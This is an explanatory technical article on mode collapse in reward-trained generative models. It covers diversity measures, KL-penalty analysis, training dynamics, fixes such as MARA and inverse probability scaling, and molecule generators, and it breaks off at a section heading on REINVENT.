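# Mode collapse in generative models trained to maximise a score, and how to detect it

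## What mode collapse is and how concentration is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model's outputs concentrate on far fewer distinct answers than the data, the training score or the task allows. A generative model is a program that has learned a probability distribution over texts, images, molecules or other objects, and a *sample* is one output drawn from that distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, but researchers now also use it for chat models, drug-design models and mathematical problem solvers.

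A clear example comes from graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A problem usually has several valid solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) gave 128 such problems to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the lack of variety. The eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem had the same colouring.

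Collapse of this kind often follows training to maximise a score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the *reward*, a number that a formula, an answer-checking program or a learned model of human preferences assigns to each output. The model being trained is the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it assigns each output y a probability π(y | x), and training shifts probability toward outputs with higher rewards. Training is *on-policy* when it uses only outputs that the current policy has just sampled. An answer that the policy no longer produces then earns no reward, so nothing raises its probability again.

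Developers often keep a copy of the model from before reward training, the *reference model*, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write the resulting reward as

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where RM is the score from a learned preference model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets the strength of this *KL penalty*; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. Since the reference model usually gives varied answers, the penalty looks like a safeguard for variety. It can be a poor one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that under common settings, such as a small β and equal rewards for all correct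 answers, the best policy under the objective tends to have a single mode.

Repetition can also come from how a model is sampled. A language model gives each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the sampler picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *temperature*. Near T = 0 the sampler almost always picks the top-scoring token, so the model repeats itself however it was trained. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which tests how varied language models' answers are, therefore sampled at T = 1. Most commercial interfaces default to settings that give less variety than this.

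### When two outputs count as the same

A *mode* is a group of outputs that count as the same answer under a stated rule, and the choice of rule can determine whether the outputs count as collapsed. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, no two of them worded identically. Comparing exact strings gives ten modes and no collapse. Merging paraphrases might give four modes, with four, three, two and one members. Grouping by the underlying image might give only two, with nine rivers and one thief. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three chat models defaulted to rivers when asked for a metaphor involving time.

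Exact matching is nearly useless for long texts because two stories or poems almost never match word for word. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems from 16 language models. The poems would seem original to an individual user, but the models relied heavily on a small set of words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) takes its title from a similar example, a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias that can keep the same idea even when its sentences change.

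Tasks with checkable answers allow a firmer rule for telling modes apart. In the benchmark that d'Aliberti and colleagues built, a program checks each answer and labels its mode. The rule still depends on the task. In graph colouring, different answers are different modes, but in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the modes are different routes to the same answer.

For open-ended requests, Zhang and colleagues proposed *functional equivalence*, under which two outputs differ only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names therefore counts as a repeat. They labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100, and its errors carry over into any count of modes based on it.

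Jain and colleagues argue that no single rule for deciding whether two responses are different works for every task. They gave language-model judges a separate definition of "different" for each type of task. The judges' verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The comparison covers only 105 pairs of responses, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap is wide.

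### The measures

Once a rule has sorted the outputs into modes, each mode i has a share p_i of the model's probability. Five quantities describe how concentrated the shares are:

- *Top-mode share*: the largest p_i.
- *Unique fraction*: the number of distinct modes among K samples, divided by K.
- *Collision probability*: the chance that two independent samples fall in the same mode, C = Σ p_i².
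- *Effective number of modes*: 1/C. It equals m when m modes are equally likely.
- *Entropy*: H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, the uncertainty about which mode comes next, in units called nats. It is zero when only one mode remains.

Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Its collision probability is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815. The effective number of modes is 1/0.815, or 1.23, so the model repeats itself as often as one with 1.23 equally likely answers. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or 0.39 nats after rounding. The table compares this model with one whose answers are equally likely and with one in which a hundred rare answers share the last tenth of the probability.

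| Shares | Number of modes | Top-mode share | Collision probability | Effective number | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of 1/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.815 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 and a hundred of 0.001 | 101 | 0.90 | 0.810 | 1.23 | 0.79 |

Between the last two rows, the number of modes rises from 3 to 101 and the entropy doubles, but the effective number stays at 1.23 because the collision probability squares each share. A mode with a share of 0.001 adds one millionth to the collision probability, so a hundred of them add only 0.0001. Entropy gives rare modes more weight, and a plain count gives a mode with a share of 0.001 the same weight as one with a share of 0.90.

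Ecologists, who met the same problem when counting species, group these measures into one family, the Hill numbers. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains that each member of the family gives the number of equally common types that would produce the observed diversity. A parameter q sets how much weight common types get. The result is the plain count of types at q = 0, the exponential of the entropy at q = 1, and the effective number defined above at q = 2. Entropy measures uncertainty, so its exponential, which is 1.48 for the second row of the table and 2.19 for the third, is easier to compare with a count.

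The measures can even move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations, sampling the training text at T = 1. In the first 13,000 words of output, the last generation used 24% fewer different words than the starting model. But its collision entropy, the base-2 logarithm of the effective number, was 0.91 bits higher, so the effective number of words had almost doubled. Rare words had disappeared, and the most frequent words made up a smaller share of the text. Srivastava recommends reporting several orders of entropy and stating the sample size.

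Sample size affects the unique fraction more than it affects the other measures. The model with shares 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 produces an average of 1.67 distinct modes in eight samples, a unique fraction of 21%. In a hundred samples, the same model produces an average of 2.99, a unique fraction of 3%. Unique fractions are therefore comparable only when they are computed from the same number of samples, K.

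The number of distinct correct answers also depends on accuracy as well as variety. Suppose the same model is always right, and a second model is right only a quarter of the time but spreads its correct answers evenly over four modes. In eight samples, the second model produces 1.61 distinct correct answers on average, slightly fewer than the first model's 1.67, even though its effective number of correct modes is 4 and the first model's is 1.23. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the collision probability among correct answers only.

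The fraction of sample pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability when the samples are independent. Ten samples form 45 pairs. For the ten metaphors about time, no pairs match under the exact-string rule, 10 match under the paraphrase rule and 36 match under the rule that compares images, giving estimates of 0, 0.22 and 0.80. Ten samples are too few to rule out a good deal of repetition, even when the estimate is 0.

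A yes-or-no rule for whether two outputs are the same is sometimes too crude. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) replaces it with a similarity score between 0 and 1, so the collision probability becomes the average similarity of two independent outputs. Two programs with nearly the same structure then count as a near-collision.

Whether a given level of concentration counts as mode collapse depends on the standard of comparison. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the population. They call a ratio above 1 mode collapse and a ratio below 1 over-dispersion, and they found both. On three large opinion surveys, three of four language models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before further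 training; on programming problems, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. D'Aliberti and colleagues compare the model with its own earlier versions and define collapse as a fall in diversity during training. Earlier versions of a finished commercial model are unavailable, so the practical standard is the set of answers that the task permits. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly concentrated by that standard, though the comparison cannot identify which stage of training was responsible.

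### One prompt and many prompts

*Per-prompt diversity* is the variety among repeated outputs for one prompt. Diversity across prompts is the variety among outputs for different prompts. Kirk and colleagues measured both using the same 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. They measured per-prompt diversity by scoring the diversity of each set of 16 and averaging the 500 scores. They measured diversity across prompts by taking the first output for each prompt and scoring those 500 outputs as one set.

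Variety at a single prompt can differ greatly from variety pooled across prompts. Srivastava computed the next-token probabilities of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at 200 fixed points in four books, with the temperature at 0.1. The effective number of next tokens was about 1.1 at a typical point but about 50 when pooled over all 200, because the likely next word changed from point to point. Similarly, an evaluation that asks a thousand different questions once each can't show whether the model would give the same answer every time to any one of them, since the answers will vary with the questions. D'Aliberti and colleagues found the graph-colouring result only because they repeated each prompt.

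Low variety across prompts is a separate fault from low variety among the answers to a single prompt. A model may give several different answers to every request and still open most of its poems with the same few phrases.

### Failures with similar names

*Model collapse* has a different cause from mode collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term for the damage that follows when developers train new models indiscriminately on the output of earlier ones. Rare cases in the tails of the original distribution disappear, even without a reward. On-policy reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own samples, but there the reward determines which samples gain probability, and the answer the model converges on may be excellent. Model collapse can end in mode collapse, since each generation may lose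 more of the original variety, but it doesn't have to. In Srivastava's runs at T = 1, GPT-2 lost rare words while its use of the remaining ones became more even.

*Overfitting* means that a model follows its training examples too closely and does badly on new cases. An overfitted generator may reproduce every training example, whereas a collapsed generator has dropped some of them. *Representation collapse* occurs when a network turns different inputs into nearly identical internal vectors. It can affect networks that don't generate anything, such as image classifiers.

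### When repetition is a fault

For many requests, a model's outputs should have only one mode. Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight types by what would count as a useful difference between responses. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so a different answer would be wrong. A model that always gives the same answer to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has collapsed, because many answers are correct. For a question about the number of divisors of 196, the answer should stay the same but the method may vary. The remaining types are random choices (such as dice rolls), design problems, encyclopedia questions, creative writing, and advice or opinions. On encyclopedia questions, a model pushed toward variety for its own sake could misstate historical events.

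Repetition does the most harm when someone draws many outputs in order to choose among them. A chemist who asks for a hundred candidate molecules and receives the same compound a hundred times has only one candidate to test. The same is true for a writer who wants ideas, and for a search program that samples many attempts at a problem and keeps the best. If the attempts are copies, the later ones use more compute without raising the chance of success. Repetition harms simulated opinion surveys in a different way, by distorting the spread of answers, which is part of what they measure.

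## A language model rewarded for answering 1 or 2: why one answer wins

Mode collapse can happen even when a model has only two possible answers. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to "Uniformly randomly generate an integer that is either 1 or 2" and to write the number between a pair of answer tags. During reinforcement learning, a program gave a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted 1 or 2 and 0 for anything else. The program scored each output separately, so it could not test whether the answers were random. A policy that always answers 1 therefore earns the same average reward as one that chooses evenly between 1 and 2.

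GX-Chen and colleagues trained the model with an ordinary KL penalty, using several random seeds and a range of penalty strengths β. Most runs learned the format and reached an average reward close to 1. All but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer. In most of these, the answer was 1, which the model was already more likely to give before training, and in the rest it was 2.

The prompt includes both answers, so the model almost certainly found the second one. The best policy under the training objective may itself favour one answer, or training may eliminate an answer even when the best policy would keep it.

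### The best policy under the objective

Without a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward, which in this task is the total probability of the two correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that gives only correct answers is then optimal. An even split between 1 and 2, a 99-to-1 split, and a policy that never answers 2 all earn an average reward of 1, so the objective does not favour variety.

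With a penalty, there is exactly one best policy. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, ζ, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / ζ.

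The objective then becomes J(π) = β ln ζ − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy. KL-regularised training therefore matches the policy to a target distribution determined by the reward, the reference model and β.

The total ζ cancels when we compare two outputs:

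ln[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β.

Suppose the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, and one earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other. At β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the last term is 100, so the higher-reward output is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, it is only 7.4 times as likely. With a weak penalty, a reward difference too small to matter to a user can determine which output the model produces.

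By the same formula, if the reference model gives every output some probability, π* does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be 10^−43, and nobody will ever see an output that unlikely in a sample.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which output wins. The two outputs are equally likely under π* when

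R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β ln[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)].

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The reward function had two peaks, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1, but the reference model gave the second a probability 6.7 times lower. The formula predicts that the preference will flip at β = 0.25 / ln 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the more common output at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

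### Equal rewards keep the reference model's preferences

In the 1-or-2 task, both answers earn the same reward, so the reward term cancels and π* keeps the reference model's ratio between them. Suppose the untrained model answers 1 with probability 0.6, answers 2 with probability 0.3 and gets the format wrong otherwise. With a small β, the best policy answers 1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time. Changing β does not change the ratio between the two answers. If the untrained model gave the answer 1 ninety-nine times as often as 2, the penalty would preserve that ratio too, and the best policy would have an effective number of modes of 1.02, which would count as collapsed by any reasonable standard.

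The formula also implies that a policy π falls short of the best possible objective by β KL(π ‖ π*). In the two-thirds example, a policy that always answers 1 has a KL divergence of ln 1.5, or 0.41, from π*. At β = 0.001, total collapse therefore lowers the objective by 0.0004, from a maximum of about 1. The best policy keeps both answers, but the objective favours it only very slightly over the collapsed one.

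### Why reversing the KL divergence is not enough

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the *reverse* KL, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the *forward* KL. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering" because of how they behave when the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it over both. A language model is flexible enough to match a two-peaked target under either divergence, so these labels alone are not a reason to choose forward KL for keeping variety.

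What matters is the target, and forward KL does not make the target even. When the reference model already covers the highest-reward outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under a forward-KL penalty is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep the reference model's ratio. An answer that starts out rare stays rare relative to the other.

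When the rewards differ, forward KL favours the higher-reward output less strongly than reverse KL does. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β is again 0.001. Under forward KL, the better output ends up about 200 times as likely as the other, compared with e^100 times under reverse KL, but it still has 99.5% of the probability.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that alternatives to reverse KL are a neglected way to limit diversity collapse. Forward KL, one such alternative, might help during training because it is an average over the reference model's outputs. A penalty computed from those outputs continues to penalise a policy for dropping an answer even after the policy stops sampling it. This could preserve the reference model's variety but would not improve on it. In the experiments of GX-Chen and colleagues, neither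 direction of KL was enough by itself.

### How a small lead grows during training

The formula for π* explains why 1 usually won, but not why some runs settled on 2. The reference model gave 1 a higher probability than 2, and the rewards were equal, so the optimal policy must also give 1 a higher probability. The runs that settled on 2 must therefore have missed the optimum.

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already suggested looking at how training changes the policy. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an equation for the change. Their simplified model gives each possible answer i its own adjustable score z_i, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities:

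p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

Let r_i be the reward for answer i and r̄ = Σ p_k r_k the policy's average reward. The *advantage* a_i = r_i − r̄ measures how much better than average the answer is. Raising z_i slightly increases p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at a rate of p_i p_k. The average reward therefore changes at a rate of

p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i.

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope, so dz_i/dt = p_i a_i. The log-ratio of two answers is the difference between their logits, which gives the result of Sinha and colleagues:

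d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

The probability p_i appears in the update because training is on-policy, so an answer that comes up twice as often receives twice as many updates. Even when two answers have identical rewards and advantages, the probability of the more common one will still grow faster.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.30, another with probability 0.20 and a wrong answer with probability 0.50. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. At first, both correct answers gain probability, but the log-ratio of the first to the second grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the first gains more.

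### Collapse without exponential growth

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. Exponential growth requires the log-ratio to rise at a steady rate. Their equation shows only that the log-ratio rises, and in this example its rate of increase falls towards zero.

When all correct answers earn 1, the advantage of each is 1 − r̄, which is the probability W of a wrong answer. As the policy improves, W shrinks, and the force separating the correct answers shrinks with it. A conserved quantity shows how fast the ratio can grow. Each correct answer's logit changes at a rate of p_i W. With Z = Σ exp(z_k), the quantity e^(−z_i) changes at a rate of

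−e^(−z_i) p_i W = −W / Z.

This rate is the same for every correct answer, so the difference e^(−z_i) − e^(−z_j) never changes.

We can choose the starting logits so that Z = 1. The two values of e^(−z) are then 1/0.30 = 3.33 and 1/0.20 = 5, and the difference between them stays at 1.67. Writing x for e^(z₁), where answer 1 is the leader, the ratio of the two correct answers is

p₁ / p₂ = 1 + 1.67x.

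The updates also leave the sum of the logits unchanged, because the values of p_i a_i add up to zero. Late in training, this makes W approximately 0.05/x². Since x grows at the rate x p₁ W, and p₁ is close to 1 by then, dx/dt is about 0.05/x. This gives x ≈ √(0.1t) and a ratio of about 0.53√t. The table shows the same example from the start.

| Time | Leading answer | Other correct answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of correct answers | Growth rate of log-ratio |
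|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.050 |
| 5.6 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.156 | 2 | 0.044 |
| 43 | 0.787 | 0.197 | 0.016 | 4 | 0.0096 |
| 335 | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.0017 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| 35,900 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.00001 |

The ratio reaches 10 at time 335. If the log-ratio had kept growing at 0.05, the ratio would have been about 28 million by then. The ratio still grows without bound, so collapse occurs in the limit, but going from 10 to 100 takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 10 did.

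The ratio grows as the square root of time only when there is a single wrong answer. With n equally likely wrong answers, each with its own logit, it grows roughly as t^(n/(n+1)), which is nearly linear when n is large. With only two outcomes whose rewards differ by Δ, the ratio eventually grows by about 2Δ per unit of time, so unequal rewards don't produce exponential growth either.

The choice of optimiser also matters, although Sinha and colleagues say it does not. The *natural gradient*, a standard alternative to ordinary gradient ascent, removes the factor p_i from the logit update in this simple model. The log-ratio then changes at a rate of r_i − r_j, so the ratio grows exponentially when r_i is greater than r_j and does not drift when the rewards are equal.

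A similar correction applies to the analysis by Lochab and colleagues. They studied *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. They conclude that the gap between correct answers widens at an accelerating rate, but their calculation treats the advantage of a correct answer as constant. When every answer in a group is correct, every score equals the average, so the group produces no update. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

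The initial lead therefore matters a great deal. If the two answers start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, their ratio is 4.8 to 1 by the time the policy is 99% accurate, compared with only 1.4 to 1 if they start at 0.26 and 0.24. This drift can make a clear favourite dominant, but it would take an extremely long time to turn a near tie into a collapse.

### Sampling noise breaks ties

Real training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, so one answer can take the lead by chance. If two correct answers are equally likely, eight correct samples will split four and four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one answer receives more updates than the other, which makes it more likely to be sampled in the next round.

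Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. They also simulated GRPO, without a KL penalty, on a small set of possible outputs, three of them correct. The policy concentrated on one correct output if it started with a higher probability than the others. Even when the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, the policy still collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which.

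Noise can concentrate probability on one answer even without any average drift. Consider REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that raises the logit of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Suppose only two answers remain, both correct, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and let η be the step size. Sampling the first answer raises the log-ratio by 2η(1 − p), and sampling the second lowers it by 2ηp, so the average change is zero.

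At p = 0.5, every sample moves the log-ratio by η. At p = 0.999, 999 samples in a thousand barely move it, and the remaining one moves it back by a large amount. The policy therefore leaves an even split faster than a lopsided one, so it spends most of a long training run in a lopsided state.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state a stronger result in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They say that with several equally good answers, one bad answer and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge on a single answer with probability 1. Their proof has a gap because it bounds the average of a quantity where the argument needs a bound on the average of its reciprocal. The weaker conclusion, that a policy will probably be lopsided late in a REINFORCE run, does not depend on that step.

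Once an answer becomes rare, training has few chances to reinforce it. An answer with probability 0.01 appears in about 8% of groups of eight samples, and one with probability 0.001 appears in about 0.8%. When an answer is missing from a group, the updates to other correct answers tend to reduce its probability further. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, although a lucky sample can still revive the answer. The expected wait for such a sample grows as the answer's probability falls.

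### What a KL penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty. But a penalty changes the objective, and the equation changes with it. The reward r_i has to be replaced by

r_i − β ln(p_i / π_ref,i),

which falls when an answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. At π*, this adjusted reward is the same for every answer, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops moving. With exact updates, two equally rewarded answers would settle at the reference model's ratio, and neither would disappear. A second theorem by Dang and colleagues agrees: if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their initial proportions.

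An *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable, also changes where training ends up. If η now stands for the strength of the bonus, the best policy is proportional to exp(R(y)/η), so equally rewarded answers are equally likely. Lochab and colleagues note that the bonus applies to all outputs, so it can also raise the probability of wrong ones.

With a weak penalty, the policy can still concentrate on one answer for a long time. In the example of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, adding a penalty of β = 0.001 gives a best policy with a ratio of 1.5. During training, however, the ratio first climbs above 10, because the pull towards the reference model is much weaker than the early drift. If a developer stopped training while the ratio was that high, the policy would look collapsed, even though the best policy under its objective has a more even split.

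Sampling makes the problem worse because training usually estimates the reverse-KL penalty from the policy's own outputs, and an answer that no longer appears in them cannot contribute to the estimate. The penalty can slow the loss of an answer, but it does little to restore one that has disappeared.

The formula for π* explains why 1 usually won, why weakening the penalty would not raise the probability of 2 relative to that of 1, and why small differences in reward can decide the outcome in other tasks. The training dynamics explain how a run can lose an answer that the best policy would keep, and how 2 can sometimes win. Neither explanation predicts how many training steps a real language model takes to collapse. The equations give each answer a separate logit, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of its outputs, so an update to one answer also affects others.

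### Changing the reward to make good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix that changes the target distribution. *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA) first sets a threshold τ for a good output. From the good outputs in the current batch, it picks the one that the reference model considers most likely and uses it as an anchor, y₀. Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. Every good output receives the new reward

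R̄(y) = R(y₀) + β ln[π_ref(y₀) / π_ref(y)].

The less likely a good output is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(y₀) exp(R(y₀)/β),

which is the same for all good outputs. They therefore become equally likely under the new target, while bad outputs keep the weights they had before.

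The adjustment can be tiny. If the reference model answers 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.3, then at β = 0.001 the reward for 2 rises from 1 to 1.0007. In the 1-or-2 experiment, the model trained with MARA kept giving both answers, and many runs approached an even split while still learning the correct format.

MARA's success suggests that the untrained model preferred 1 strongly enough to make the ordinary runs' target lopsided. MARA's pull towards an even split is no stronger than the ordinary penalty's pull towards the reference ratio, because both scale with β. If the ordinary penalty had failed only because its pull was weak, MARA should have failed too.

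GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA on open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, against a learned reward model and counted the distinct answers among ten responses to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, 4.14 after MARA with reverse KL and 4.62 after MARA with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the reverse-KL result is indistinguishable from no change. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model, but it did not improve on GRPO when diversity was measured by how similar the responses were in meaning. The evidence for MARA is weaker in open-ended writing than in the 1-or-2 task.

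MARA makes individual outputs equally likely, but some modes can still be more likely than others. In the 1-or-2 task, an output includes any reasoning the model writes before its answer. If many more acceptable outputs ended in 1 than in 2, a policy that made them all equally likely would still answer 1 more often.

### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues instead remove the extra weight that common answers receive. Their method, *inverse probability scaling*, divides the reward for an outcome by its current probability and treats that probability as a fixed number when computing the update. The factor p_i in the original equation cancels, leaving

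dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k.

The logits stop changing when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example with correct answers at 0.30 and 0.20, the log-ratio now changes at a rate of −0.10 × 2 = −0.20. The more likely answer's relative advantage shrinks until both correct answers have a probability of 0.5.

The method estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. If a group of eight contains five 1s and three 2s, each 1 receives a scaled reward of 8/5 = 1.6, and each 2 receives 8/3 = 2.67. The group's average scaled reward is 2, so the update makes 1 less likely and 2 more likely, although both answers are correct.

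Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a *hyper-grid*, an artificial task in which a policy starts at one corner of a grid and repeatedly chooses to move along an axis or stop. The reward depends on where it stops. The grid has four equally good high-reward regions in two dimensions and sixteen in four dimensions. They compared GRPO, GRPO with inverse probability scaling, and FlowRL, which is meant to match a distribution set by the reward. All three had an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

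In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL concentrated on one of the four high-reward regions, while the scaled method covered all four. The table gives the distance between each policy's final positions and a distribution proportional to reward.

| Method | Distance in two dimensions | Distance in four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

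Inverse probability scaling reduced the distance by 89% in two dimensions but by only 29% in four. The measure also favours this method, which is designed to produce a reward-proportional distribution, while GRPO is not. GRPO's loss of three of the four regions is stronger evidence of collapse, because those regions were as good as the one it kept.

In a second grid experiment, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other, so the first began with a lead. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up at the easier destination almost every time. With scaling, the policy continued to visit both at similar rates. It still used only a few of the available paths to each, so the method preserved variety only across destinations, which were the outcomes Sinha and colleagues had defined.

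A developer who uses inverse probability scaling must therefore decide in advance which outputs count as the same. MARA instead requires a threshold for what counts as good. Making probabilities proportional to reward can also be a poor goal when many outcomes are mediocre. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best outcome receives only 9% of the probability. This problem does not arise when every reward is either 0 or 1.

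The frequency estimates are another weakness, because a rare answer can receive a very large scaled reward from a single appearance. Sinha and colleagues therefore set a minimum value for the estimated probability. In one reasoning task, the trained model recovered between 18% and 44% of the valid answers, depending on that minimum and the group size. Both research groups also report gains with molecule generators. But neither method can adjust the reward of an answer that never appears in a batch, so both work best when they start before the alternatives have disappeared.

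## Molecule generators that keep proposing the same compound

Chemists use generative models to suggest compounds that might become drugs. The model usually writes each molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text in which letters stand for atoms and digits show where rings close. Ethanol is CCO, and benzene is c1ccccc1. A second program predicts a useful property, such as how strongly the molecule binds to a protein involved in a disease, and reinforcement learning trains the generator to propose molecules with higher predicted scores. *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (Gummesson Svensson, Tyrchan and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that there may be up to 10^60 drug-like molecules to search.

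Unlike the reward in the 1-or-2 task, which was always right, a predictor of drug activity is often wrong. Blaschke, Engkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-assisted reinforcement learning for diverse molecular de novo design*, built one for the dopamine receptor DRD2. Its balanced accuracy was 0.95 on compounds it had not been trained on. But because inactive compounds greatly outnumbered active ones, the published figures imply that about two in five of the test compounds it labelled active were inactive.

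If a hundred candidates are nearly identical, they probably share the same prediction error, and one failed experiment may rule out all of them. Even a compound that binds as well as predicted may be toxic or impractical to make. Chemists therefore want a varied set of high-scoring candidates, not just the one with the highest score.

### Scaffolds, fingerprints and Tanimoto similarity

Chemists often compare the *scaffolds* of two molecules to decide whether they count as the same. A Bemis-Murcko scaffold consists of a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains. Aspirin and paracetamol are different drugs with the same scaffold, a single benzene ring. Replacing one carbon in that ring with nitrogen changes the scaffold but not the *carbon skeleton*, which treats every atom as carbon and every bond as single.

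A *fingerprint* lists the small structural features that a molecule contains, such as each atom together with its neighbours. The *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The Tanimoto distance is 1 minus the similarity.

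These rules can conflict. Two molecules with different scaffolds may have nearly identical fingerprints, and a large side chain can give two molecules with the same scaffold quite different fingerprints.

### REINVENT and its memory of scaffolds

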